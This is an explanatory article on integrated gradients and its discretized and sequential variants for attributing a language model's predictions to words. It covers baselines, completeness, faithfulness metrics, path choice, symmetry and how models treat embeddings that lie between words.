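# Discretized and Sequential Integrated Gradients for Word Embeddings

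## How integrated gradients scores the words of a sentence

Integrated gradients (IG) explains an output of a neural network by giving each part of the input a score, or attribution, for its contribution to that output. If a classifier labels a film review as positive, IG scores each word of the review. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed the method and applied it to image, text and chemistry models. One of the text models classified questions by the type of answer wanted, and the attributions showed an unintended correlation in which the name "charles" made the model more likely to choose the label "yes/no question".

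To compute the scores, IG runs the model on a series of inputs between an uninformative starting point and the real input. The midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a dim photograph, but the midpoint between two words usually isn't a word. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) addresses this with discretized integrated gradients (DIG), which bends the series towards real words. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) introduces a variant (SIG) that moves one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. Both variants keep most of the original calculation.

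### A sentence as a stack of numbers

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unwatchable" might become "un", "watch" and "able"). Papers on IG mostly call both "words". The model then looks up an embedding for each token, which is the vector that represents the token at the model's input. In the standard size of BERT, a language model from 2018, this vector has 768 entries. A sentence of $N$ words therefore enters the model as $N$ vectors with $d$ entries each, and Enguehard treats the whole model as a function $F$ that takes those $N \times d$ numbers and returns a single number. For a sentiment classifier, that number is the probability or raw score of the class under study.

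$F$ can be differentiated because it accepts any stack of the right size, including stacks that correspond to no text. The gradient $\partial F / \partial x_{ij}$ is the rate at which the output changes when entry $j$ of word $i$ changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. In a linear model, the gradient is the entry's coefficient, and multiplying it by the entry's value gives the entry's contribution. The same product, gradient times input, is the obvious first attempt at an attribution for a deep network.

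It can fail badly, because the gradient of a deep network varies from place to place and may be close to zero at the real input even for a word that settled the outcome. This is saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a function of one variable,

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The function climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. If the input is 2 and the point of comparison is 0, the output has risen by 1 and $x$ is the only possible cause, yet the gradient at 2 is 0 and so is the attribution.

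The output of a confident classifier can also be nearly flat. A two-class model often turns its raw score into a probability $p$ with the logistic function, whose slope, $p(1-p)$, is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. This factor shrinks every word's gradient by the same proportion, so it doesn't change their order. Flat regions deeper in the network are more harmful because they can eliminate one word's gradient and leave another's intact.

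### The straight line from baseline to input

IG gets around saturation by collecting gradients on the way to the flat region as well as in it. It starts from a baseline $x'$, an uninformative input. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used a vector of zeros in place of every word. They reasoned that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero vector represents the least possible importance, though they concede that an all-zero input is not valid for a text model. Other common choices are the embeddings of [PAD], the filler token that brings texts to equal length, and [MASK], the token that replaces hidden words when models like BERT are trained. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes on attribution, also lists the average embedding and warns that the choice of baseline can change the scores dramatically.

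From the baseline, IG follows a straight line to the real input $x$. A number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 marks the position, and the point at $\alpha$ is $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. The attribution of entry $j$ of word $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij}(x) = (x_{ij} - x'_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ij}} \, d\alpha .$$

The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is how much this entry changes from one end of the line to the other. IG thus multiplies gradient by value, as in the linear case, but uses the average gradient over many points instead of the gradient at one.

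A reader wants one score per word, not 768. As Sanyal and Ren describe the standard practice, one adds up the entries:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \mathrm{IG}_{ij}(x).$$

The sign of the total shows whether the word raised (positive) or lowered (negative) the output relative to the baseline. Because the entries are added, a word with large positive and large negative entries can score near zero, just like a word with no influence.

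Nobody can solve the integral by hand for a language model, so in practice a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points, a Riemann sum, takes its place:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij}(x) \approx (x_{ij} - x'_{ij}) \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ij}} .$$

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, and the backward pass computes the gradients for all the words together. With $m$ steps, the method therefore needs $m$ gradient computations, regardless of the sentence's length.

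The whole sentence shares one position $\alpha$, so all its words move together. For the sentence "the film was not good" with [PAD] as the baseline, the model receives five vectors at $\alpha = 0.5$, each halfway between [PAD] and the actual word. The gradient for "good" at that point describes how the output responds to changes in the halfway vector for "good" while "not" and the other words are also halfway. No word reaches its full value until $\alpha = 1$. DIG and SIG both start from the dispute over whether gradients at such inputs are misleading.

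### A worked example

Suppose that embeddings have a single entry, that "good" has the value 1.5 and "film" the value 0.5, and that the baseline is 0 for both. Let the model be a two-word version of the saturating function above,

$$F(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2).$$

The output is 0 at the baseline and 1 for "good film", and it stops rising once the two values add up to 1. Here is the calculation with five steps.

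| Step | $\alpha$ | "good" | "film" | $F$ | Gradient for each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Gradient times input would use only the last row, which gives both words a score of zero. The average gradient over the five rows is 0.4, so "good" scores 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 and "film" scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The gradient is 1 along exactly half of the line, so the exact integral gives scores of 0.75 and 0.25. Using 25 steps gives closer estimates of 0.72 and 0.24.

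Because the words move together, "film" stops receiving credit halfway along the line. Its own value is only 0.25 at that point, but "good" has already raised the sum past 1.

### Completeness and Delta

The exact scores in the example add up to 1, which is also the difference between the output for "good film" and the output at the baseline. That is no accident. IG has the property of completeness:

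$$\sum_{i,j} \mathrm{IG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

The chain rule gives the rate at which $F$ changes with $\alpha$ as the sum, over all entries, of the gradient times $(x_{ij} - x'_{ij})$. Integrating this rate from 0 to 1 shows that the total change in $F$ equals the sum of all the attributions. The proof requires only that $F$ be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which holds for the usual networks.

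Completeness lets one read the scores as shares of the difference between the model's output for the sentence and its output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the scores sum to roughly the output itself, but a sentiment model may not have one. If it assigns a probability of 0.6 to "positive" for a row of [PAD] tokens and 0.95 for the review, the scores of the review's words sum to 0.35. Completeness also fixes only the total. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 for "good" and "film" would satisfy it just as well, and integrating along other paths between the same two points divides the same sum differently.

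Where completeness earns its keep is as a check on the arithmetic. The Riemann sum is an approximation, and the amount by which its total misses the target is the quantity that Enguehard calls Delta:

$$\mathrm{Delta} = \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{Attr}_{ij}(x) - \big(F(x) - F(x')\big),$$

with $\mathrm{Attr}_{ij}$ standing for the computed scores of whatever method is under test. In the example Delta is −0.2 with five steps and −0.04 with twenty-five. For real networks Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough to approximate the integral within 5%, and they advise users to check the total and add steps if it is off. Their translation model, which was highly nonlinear, took 100 to 1,000.

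Sanyal and Ren tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and found an error of 8.1% with 10 steps, 3.4% with 30, 1.2% with 100 and 0.7% with 300. Enguehard tested BERT and measured the error, Delta, in the units of the model's output. It was 0.304 with 50 steps and 0.055 with 250.

### Log-odds, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A Delta of zero shows that the integral was computed accurately, but it is no evidence that the model relied on the highest-scoring words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, call an explanation faithful if it identifies the inputs that influenced the prediction, and plausible if people find it agreeable. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, people may agree with an explanation that highlights "dull" in a bad review, even if the model classified the review as negative because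 of the director's name.

To test faithfulness, researchers take away or isolate the words with the highest scores and run the model again. Let $\hat{y}$ be the class that the model predicts for the full text $x$, and $p(\hat{y} \mid x)$ its probability. Let $r$ be the top-scored words, $x \setminus r$ the text without them, and $x^{(r)}$ the text with a filler token in their places. For one text,

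$$\text{log-odds} = \log \frac{p(\hat{y} \mid x^{(r)})}{p(\hat{y} \mid x)},$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus r),$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid r),$$

and the published figures are averages over a test set. Lower is better for log-odds, so the best values are strongly negative. Higher is better for comprehensiveness: the prediction ought to weaken once its supposed grounds are gone. For sufficiency lower is better, since the top words alone ought to reproduce the prediction. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from DeYoung and colleagues. Log-odds is older, and its name is loose, because the formula compares probabilities and not odds.

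Suppose a classifier gives the five-word review "the plot is truly dull" a 0.95 probability of being negative. The top 20% of its words is one word, which is "dull" under attribution A and "truly" under attribution B. The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity, deleting a word has the same effect as replacing it.

| | A: "dull" on top | B: "truly" on top |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the top word | 0.40 | 0.93 |
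| Probability with only the top word | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds (lower is better) | −0.865 | −0.021 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.65 |

Attribution A scores better on every metric. Comprehensiveness cannot exceed 1, but log-odds has no lower bound, so a few reviews with very large drops in probability can dominate the average log-odds. For example, a review whose probability drops from 0.95 to 0.001 adds 0.949 to the total comprehensiveness and −6.9 to the total log-odds.

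The appendix of the DIG paper reverses the two probabilities in its formula for comprehensiveness, subtracting the original from the altered one. Under that formula a good attribution would get a negative value, but Sanyal and Ren say that higher scores are better, and their tables give positive values for good attributions. For IG on DistilBERT, with short film reviews, they report a log-odds of −0.950, meaning that the probability fell to about 39% of its original value in geometric mean, and a comprehensiveness of 0.248. The printed formula would make the comprehensiveness −0.248. They describe sufficiency as following the same pattern, so its formula is reversed too. The tables agree with the definitions of DeYoung and colleagues, and the error seems to be confined to the appendix.

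The filler token that replaces removed words may also affect log-odds. Sanyal and Ren delete words for comprehensiveness but replace them with padding for log-odds. In time_interpret, the library that contains the SIG code, all three metrics by default take the top 20% of features and use zero as the replacement value. Gradient times input uses no baseline, so its scores should not depend on whether [PAD] or [MASK] is chosen as the baseline for the other methods. But for BERT on one set of film reviews, Enguehard reports a log-odds of −0.438 for gradient times input in the [MASK] experiments and −0.806 in the [PAD] experiments, while comprehensiveness is 0.143 in both. The most likely explanation is that the filler in the log-odds metric changed along with the baseline. Log-odds values from the two sets of experiments are therefore not directly comparable.

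On these metrics, a more accurate integral apparently makes the explanation hardly any better. When Sanyal and Ren went from 30 steps to 300, the error of IG fell from 3.4% to 0.7%, but log-odds moved from −0.950 to −0.940, which is very slightly worse. In Enguehard's test, five times as many steps improved log-odds from −0.981 to −0.999. Beyond a few dozen steps, then, any problems with IG's scores on these models are unlikely to come from the coarseness of the sum.

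### The models and datasets of the comparisons

The papers on DIG and SIG test their methods on the same three language models: BERT, DistilBERT, and RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but a more thorough training procedure. Both papers use versions from the company Hugging Face, each already fine-tuned (trained further) to classify the texts of one dataset as positive or negative.

All three datasets consist of English film reviews. SST2 contains single sentences that average about 25 words, and its test set has 1,821 of them. Rotten Tomatoes has 5,331 positive and 5,331 negative sentences. IMDB's test set has 25,000 full-length reviews. Sanyal and Ren used the entire SST2 test set but only 2,000 random reviews from each of the other two datasets, to save computation. They tested three models on each dataset, for a total of nine settings.

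In all nine, $r$ is the top 20% of words, or about five words in a typical SST2 sentence. DeYoung and colleagues had instead matched the average length of the passages that human annotators marked, and they also averaged over cuts from 1% to 50%. Enguehard kept the 20% cut and the rest of the set-up, and used 50 steps for IG and 30 for DIG. He notes two limitations of the set-up, which are that the three models have similar architectures and that the task is always the sentiment of English text. The two papers differ most in their baseline, which is [PAD] for Sanyal and Ren and [MASK] in Enguehard's main tables.

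These nine settings can be used to test the argument from saturation, since both papers also evaluate gradient times input. With the [PAD] baseline of Sanyal and Ren, IG had better log-odds in seven of the nine settings, often by a factor of two or more. Gradient times input was ahead for BERT on IMDB (−0.731 against −0.641) and, narrowly, on Rotten Tomatoes. With Enguehard's [MASK] baseline, IG won all nine. Averaging gradients along a line seems to improve on using only the gradient at its end, but the advantage depends on the baseline from which the line starts.

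## What a change of path does to the scores

The baseline and the sentence fix the two ends of IG's line, but they don't fix the route between them. Sundararajan and colleagues use the name path method for any attribution that integrates the gradient along some route from baseline to input. A path is a function $\gamma(t)$ with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$, and the score of entry $j$ of word $i$ is

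$$A_{ij} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_{ij}} \, \gamma_{ij}'(t) \, dt .$$

The first factor is the gradient at the current point, and the second is the entry's speed there. On the straight line the speed is always $x_{ij} - x'_{ij}$, so it can be taken outside the integral, which gives the formula for IG. On other paths the speed varies, and the gradient gets more weight where the entry moves faster.

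Researchers who explain image classifiers have tried many other paths. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists, among others, paths that gradually sharpen a blurred image, paths that move the features with the smallest gradients at each step, and paths that stay within what a generative model can produce. According to *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026), a set of axioms determines the attribution formula for any given path, so the remaining question is which path to use.

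### Every path gives the same total

The chain-rule argument for IG's completeness holds for any path from $x'$ to $x$, not just a straight line. With $\gamma_{ij}'(t)$ in place of the constant speed $x_{ij} - x'_{ij}$, the scores still sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, because by the gradient theorem the sum depends only on the endpoints. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) states that all path methods satisfy completeness and differ only in their choice of path.

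The theorem needs a slightly stronger condition than the one Sundararajan and colleagues gave, that $F$ be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point to $\max(a, b)$, which meets that condition but has no partial derivatives where $a = b$. Every point on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has $a = b$, so the IG scores for that path are undefined. Their corrected version requires a limit on how steep $F$ can be and requires $F$ to be differentiable at almost every point of the path itself. BERT's layers use smooth activation functions, so the exception matters little for BERT.

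Completeness cannot help in choosing between paths, because a bad path can give a Delta near zero as easily as a good one.

### Credit moves only where words interact

If the total is fixed, a new path can only change how it is divided among the words, and for some models even the division stays the same. Suppose the model is additive, so that $F(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i)$ and each $f_i$ depends on one word alone. The gradient for word $i$ then doesn't depend on the other words, so the argument above applies to each $f_i$ separately, and word $i$ scores $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$ on every path.

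Two small functions show what happens when words do interact. Let each word have a single entry, $a$ or $b$, which goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 in the sentence. The output of $F = ab$ reaches 1 only when both words are present, roughly as "not bad" is praise only with both of its words. In $F = a + b - ab$ either word is enough, as with "superb" and "flawless" in the same review. Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 in the sentence.

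For $F = ab$, the gradient for $a$ is $b$ and the gradient for $b$ is $a$. On the straight path $a = b = t$, each word scores $\int_0^1 t \, dt = 1/2$. Now let $b$ lag behind, with $a = t$ and $b = t^2$:

$$A_a = \int_0^1 t^2 \, dt = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad A_b = \int_0^1 t \cdot 2t \, dt = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Word $b$ gains because it moves mostly late, when $a$ is already large and the output responds strongly to $b$. For $F = a + b - ab$, the gradients with respect to $a$ and $b$ are $1 - b$ and $1 - a$. The straight path again gives 1/2 each, but on the curved path $a$ gains because it moves earlier.

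| Path | $a + b$ | $ab$ | $a + b - ab$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, $a = b = t$ | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Curved, $a = t$, $b = t^2$ | 1 and 1 | 1/3 and 2/3 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| First $a$, then $b$ | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

The table gives the score of $a$ first. IG gives the last two functions the same scores, although one requires both words and the other requires only one. The curved path gives them different scores, but it also scores one word twice as high as the other, even though the two play identical roles.

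A general formula accounts for these differences. Take two paths along which $a$ only rises, one of which runs above the other in the sense that $b$ is larger at each value of $a$, and let $R$ be the region between them. Then

$$A_a^{\text{upper}} - A_a^{\text{lower}} = \iint_R \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial a \, \partial b} \, da \, db .$$

The mixed derivative under the integral measures how the two words interact, as the rate at which the gradient for one word changes when the other word moves. It is 0 for the additive function, so no credit moves between the words. For $ab$ it is 1 everywhere, so the credit that moves equals the area between the paths. This agrees with Lerma and Lucas's picture of the same function, where the score of $a$ is the area under the path and the score of $b$ is the area above it. The area between the diagonal and the curve $b = a^2$ is 1/6, which equals the drop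 in the score of $a$ from 1/2 to 1/3.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that IG, which follows a straight path, splits the credit for a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, with each input measured from its baseline. In $a^{100}b$, for example, $a$ receives 100/101 of the credit. The curved path gives the same scores for $ab$ as the straight path gives for $ab^2$, because letting $b$ follow $t^2$ has the same effect as counting it twice.

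DIG lets words cover different shares of the distance between baseline and input at the same step. Its scores may therefore differ from IG's because some words moved earlier than others, whether or not its points lie closer to real words.

### When only one word moves

Suppose that word $i$ travels from its baseline embedding to its true embedding while every other word stays put. The speeds of all the other entries are zero, so the whole change in output belongs to word $i$:

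$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} A_{ij} = F(\text{end}) - F(\text{start}).$$

Here too, the path does not affect the score of a single word. Bending it shifts credit among the word's 768 entries, but the reported score is the sum of those credits. For example, if $a$ and $b$ in $F = ab$ are two entries of one word, the straight path gives them 1/2 each and the curved path gives them 1/3 and 2/3, so the word scores 1 either way.

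This is the case in SIG, where each word has its own path, starting from the sentence with only that word replaced. The theorem applies to each of these $N$ paths. Enguehard states the result as completeness for each word and notes that the scores of different words need not sum to $F(x) - F(x')$ (in the toy functions, both words score 1 for $ab$ and 0 for $a + b - ab$). He also programmed a combination of DIG and SIG. If its paths keep SIG's endpoints, its word totals before normalisation can differ from SIG's only because the integral is approximated.

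### The dispute over monotone paths

Sanyal and Ren let DIG's path bend but require it to be monotone, meaning that each entry must move from its baseline value to its final value without reversing or overshooting. DIG builds its points from vocabulary words, called anchor words, and alters their entries wherever they would break this rule. Sanyal and Ren require a monotone path because, they say, a Riemann sum can approximate the integral only on such a path.

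Enguehard replies that a Riemann–Stieltjes sum has no such limitation. It divides the journey at times $t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_m$ and multiplies each gradient by the signed distance that the entry travels in that interval:

$$A_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial F(\gamma(c_k))}{\partial x_{ij}} \big[ \gamma_{ij}(t_{k+1}) - \gamma_{ij}(t_k) \big], \qquad t_k \le c_k \le t_{k+1}.$$

The times must be in order, but an entry's position can move backwards. When it does, the bracket is negative, and the sum subtracts what the overshoot added. For $F(x) = x^2$ on a path from 0 to 1.5 and back to 1, the exact integral is 2.25 − 1.25 = 1, which equals $F(1) - F(0)$.

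Enguehard is right about this, and DIG's own sum already multiplies each gradient by a signed step. A detour is longer, so it may need more steps for the same accuracy, but that only adds computation.

He then cites Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, as showing that implementation invariance, completeness and sensitivity hold on non-monotone paths. The first two do, but "sensitivity" names two different properties, and only one of them holds on these paths.

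| Property | Requirement | Monotone paths | Non-monotone paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$ | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity | A weighted sum of models gets the same weighted sum of their scores | Yes | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function get the same scores | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitivity(b) | An input that the function ignores scores zero | Yes | Yes |
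| Sensitivity(a) | If only one input differs from the baseline and the output changes, that input's score is not zero | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Non-decreasing positivity | If moving inputs towards their final values never lowers the output, no score is negative | Yes | Not guaranteed |

Lundstrom and colleagues demonstrate the last failure with $F = ab$, a baseline of (0, 0), an input of (1, 0), and a path that detours through (0, 1) and (1, 1). The output is 0 at both ends, and IG gives both $a$ and $b$ a score of 0. On the detour, $a$ rises while $b$ is 1, which gives $a$ a score of 1. Then $b$ falls back to 0 while $a$ is 1, which gives $b$ a score of −1. So $b$ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output and it ends at the value where it started.

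With $F = a(1 - b)$, the same detour breaks sensitivity(a). The output rises from 0 to 1, and $a$ is the only input that differs from the baseline. But $a$ moves while $b$ is 1, which makes the gradient for $a$ zero, so $a$ scores 0 and $b$ scores 1.

There is no limit to the distortion. For $F = ab$, Lundstrom and colleagues consider a path that runs $n$ times clockwise around the edge of the unit square and then follows the diagonal to (1, 1). The scores are $0.5 + n$ and $0.5 - n$, so ten laps give 10.5 and −9.5, which still sum to 1. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) raises the same weakness of completeness, that large positive and negative scores can cancel in the total and still mislead about each input.

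There is a good reason to prefer monotone paths, but it differs from the one Sanyal and Ren give. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that, for continuously differentiable models, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, sensitivity(b) and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is a monotone path method or an average of such methods.

Monotonicity protects word scores less than this suggests, because it applies to each embedding entry separately, while a word's score is the total over its entries. If the embedding space were rotated and the model undid the rotation in its first step, the same curve would give every word the same total as before, but entries that used to move in one direction might reverse direction along the way. Only the straight line stays monotone under every rotation.

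### Symmetry and the case for the straight line

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the simplest path and the one that preserves symmetry. Two inputs are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output. A method preserves symmetry if symmetric inputs with the same baseline value and the same final value always get equal scores. In $F = ab$, the two words are symmetric and both go from 0 to 1, so scores of 1/2 and 1/2 satisfy the property. The curved path violates it by giving $a$ 1/3 and $b$ 2/3 only because $b$ moved later.

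Their proof generalizes this example. If a path from all zeros to all ones is not straight, one input is larger than another on some stretch of it. Take a function that is symmetric in these two inputs, behaves like their product on that stretch and is constant elsewhere. The smaller input then gets the higher score, even though the function treats both the same. They concluded that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

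That conclusion is too strong because symmetry restricts a path only when two inputs share the same baseline and final values, as Lerma and Lucas point out. They construct a path with an extra curved term that vanishes in exactly those cases, so it preserves symmetry but bends in all others. They call this path artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line without a justification. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the claim by adding a second requirement, that scores should not change when an input's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. This forces the path to keep the same shape for all inputs and baselines, and among monotone path methods only IG meets both requirements.

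Even the repaired result doesn't show that the straight line is best. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that several sets of axioms single out IG, but that each set fixes the class of attributions and the path in advance. Averages over several paths can also preserve symmetry. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline to their final values and averages over all orders. For $\min(a, b)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), IG gives all the credit to $a$, the smaller value, while Shapley–Shubik gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". A single curved path can also respect the symmetries of a particular model. Salek and Enguehard argue this for geodesic paths, which avoid the model's steep regions.

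Sanyal and Ren claim implementation invariance, sensitivity, linearity and completeness for DIG, but not symmetry. A path through anchor words changes different embedding entries at different rates, so two interchangeable entries can get unequal scores. This matters less for whole words. If a sentence contains the same word twice and the model treats the two positions alike, DIG finds the same path for both copies and gives them the same score. BERT also encodes each word's position, so two words will rarely be exactly symmetric.

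Enguehard says that SIG preserves symmetry among the entries of one word but not in general. His counterexample, a model with $F(x_1, x_2) = F(x_2, x_1)$ and two identical words, fails. He expects the words to score differently because their baselines differ, but the first scores $F(x, x) - F(\text{[MASK]}, x)$ and the second $F(x, x) - F(x, \text{[MASK]})$, and these are equal because $F$ is symmetric. His conclusion does hold for single entries in different words. An example is $F = uvw$, where $u$ and $v$ belong to one word, $w$ belongs to another, and all three go from 0 to 1. Swapping $u$ and $w$ never changes the output, but under SIG, before normalisation, $u$ scores 1/2 and $w$ scores 1.

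## Whether points between words mislead the gradient

Sanyal and Ren bend IG's straight path because they distrust gradients at points that correspond to no word. Enguehard moves one word at a time to avoid sentences in which every word is such a point. The argument against the straight line has four steps: points on the line lie far from any word, the model behaves abnormally at these points, the abnormal gradients make up much of the integral, and the ranking of the words is therefore wrong.

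Each step of the argument can fail even if the earlier ones hold. A model may respond sensibly to embeddings it never received in training. It may respond badly only on a part of the path too short to affect the average gradient. Or the distortion may be the same for every word, so the ranking of words stays the same.

### The distance to the nearest word

BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, each a point in a 768-dimensional space. Nearly all of that space is empty, so a straight line between two embeddings will almost never hit a third. To estimate the distances roughly, suppose that all embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, as random vectors in high dimensions nearly are. Any two words are then 1.41 apart, and the midpoint between them is 0.71 from both and 1.22 from every other word. Real embeddings are less regular, but the midpoint of a line is always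 half as far from the word as the baseline is.

The model might still treat the midpoint as some other word. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* by telling language models to repeat a word whose embedding lay between "apples" and "bananas". Only tokens related to those two words came up. Sanyal and Ren's word-approximation error (WAE) is the average distance from the points on a path to the nearest real word embedding. A lower WAE is only loosely associated with better log-odds or comprehensiveness.

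So the points do lie away from words, almost by definition. That alone is no defect in an attribution.

### Three meanings of "manifold"

Critics of the straight-line path often say that its points are "off the manifold". A manifold is a set that looks flat up close, like the surface of the Earth, and the meaning of the criticism depends on which set the critic is referring to.

For text, the obvious candidate is the set of real word embeddings. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested whether these points lie on a smooth surface. On a surface with $d$ dimensions, the number of tokens within a radius $r$ of a given token grows roughly as $r^d$, so a plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius is roughly a straight line with slope $d$. A significant change in slope means that the token's surroundings are irregular,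 or at least very strongly curved. The test flagged 68 of 50,257 tokens in GPT-2, 54 of 50,254 in Pythia 6.9B, and 33 and 40 of 32,016 in Llemma 7B and Mistral 7B.

These are only about one token in a thousand, and the test cannot show that the others are regular. But the estimated number of dimensions also varies greatly within a model, whereas a connected manifold has the same number everywhere. At small radii in GPT-2, the lower quartile is 20 and the upper quartile is 531. Robinson and colleagues warn that shortest distances along such a set may be unstable and may not correspond to differences in meaning. IG may therefore have no smooth surface of words for its path to follow. The path can jump from the neighbourhood of one word to that of another, as DIG's does, or cross the gaps between them.

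In work on images, "manifold" usually means the set of realistic inputs. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024) learns this set with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from the list. The path is the shortest route between the baseline and the input in the compressed space, where the length of a step is how much the reconstructed image changes. The method also trains the classifier on reconstructions, so the points along the path resemble the images it was trained on. The attributions look less noisy than IG's and are harder to manipulate with small changes to the image. All the experiments use images. A version for text would need a generative model of whole sentences, because a list of acceptable words does not determine which combinations make sense.

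Geodesic IG, the method of Salek and Enguehard, takes its geometry from the model under explanation and not from data. The length of a step is the size of the change in the model's output, so for a model with a single output the length of a path is

$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \left| \frac{d}{dt} F(\gamma(t)) \right| dt .$$

Moving through a flat region adds no length to a path, and a path on which the output rises and falls repeatedly is long. The shortest path, or geodesic, therefore avoids steep regions as far as it can. It is not unique, because any path on which the output never reverses has the minimum length, $|F(x) - F(x')|$. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that the metric is degenerate, and their approximations determine which path they use. For inputs with few dimensions, they search a graph of nearby sample points, and for images they optimise a curve that avoids large gradients.

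They illustrate the problem with two interlocking crescents of points and a small classifier that is almost flat except at the boundary between them. Points deep inside one crescent get nearly the same output, yet IG's scores for the two coordinates differ greatly among them, because some of the straight lines spend much of their length in the steep boundary region. Large positive and negative scores can cancel, so the total is correct all the same. To rule this out, Salek and Enguehard add a requirement that they call no-cancellation completeness:

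$$\sum_i |A_i| = |F(x) - F(x')| .$$

Scores of 11 and −10 satisfy ordinary completeness for an output difference of 1, but they fail this test because their absolute values sum to 21, not 1. The paper states that a path method passes if and only if its path is a geodesic. The linear model $F = 2a - b$, with both inputs going from 0 to 1, is a counterexample. Every path gives scores of 2 for $a$ and −1 for $b$, so the absolute values sum to 3 although the output rises by 1. The straight line is a geodesic here because the output rises steadily along it, but it still fails the test.

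The requirement is also unsuitable for text, because no score can have the opposite sign from the total. A mostly favourable review with one complaint should have scores of both signs. Geodesic IG's experiments used the synthetic crescents and photographs from the Pascal VOC collection, where the method beat IG on comprehensiveness and log-odds. They did not include text.

| Set or geometry | What makes a path good | Method | Tested on |
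|---|---|---|---|
| Real word embeddings | Its points are close to words | DIG | Text |
| Realistic inputs, learned from data | Its points resemble the data | Manifold IG | Images |
| The model's own gradients | The output does not rise and fall needlessly | Geodesic IG | Synthetic points, images |

Staying close to real words can conflict with avoiding steep regions. Geodesic IG does not penalize a path for crossing a flat region, even one far from every word, and a path through real words may cross several steep regions if the words differ in sentiment.

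### How models respond to blended embeddings

Experiments by Marro and colleagues suggest that points between words do not make models behave erratically. They tested six models: Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B, Phi 3 Medium, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. They took questions such as "Are apples red?" and moved the embedding of "apples" along a straight line to that of "bananas". The answer shifted smoothly between "yes" and "no". When asked whether the item was a fruit, the models answered "yes" along the whole line.

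A blend can also have properties of its own. For blends in the middle, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral gave "green" as the most common colour instead of the red or yellow expected at the ends, and Gemma 2 did so to some extent. Marro and colleagues conclude that these embeddings have meaning for the models, but not one that matches human intuition.

They extended the test to 50 pairs of objects, with four yes-or-no questions per pair and 40 steps between the objects. They measured smoothness by the steepest change in the answer, relative to its whole range. The answers changed less smoothly in Llama 2 and Gemma 2 than in the other models.

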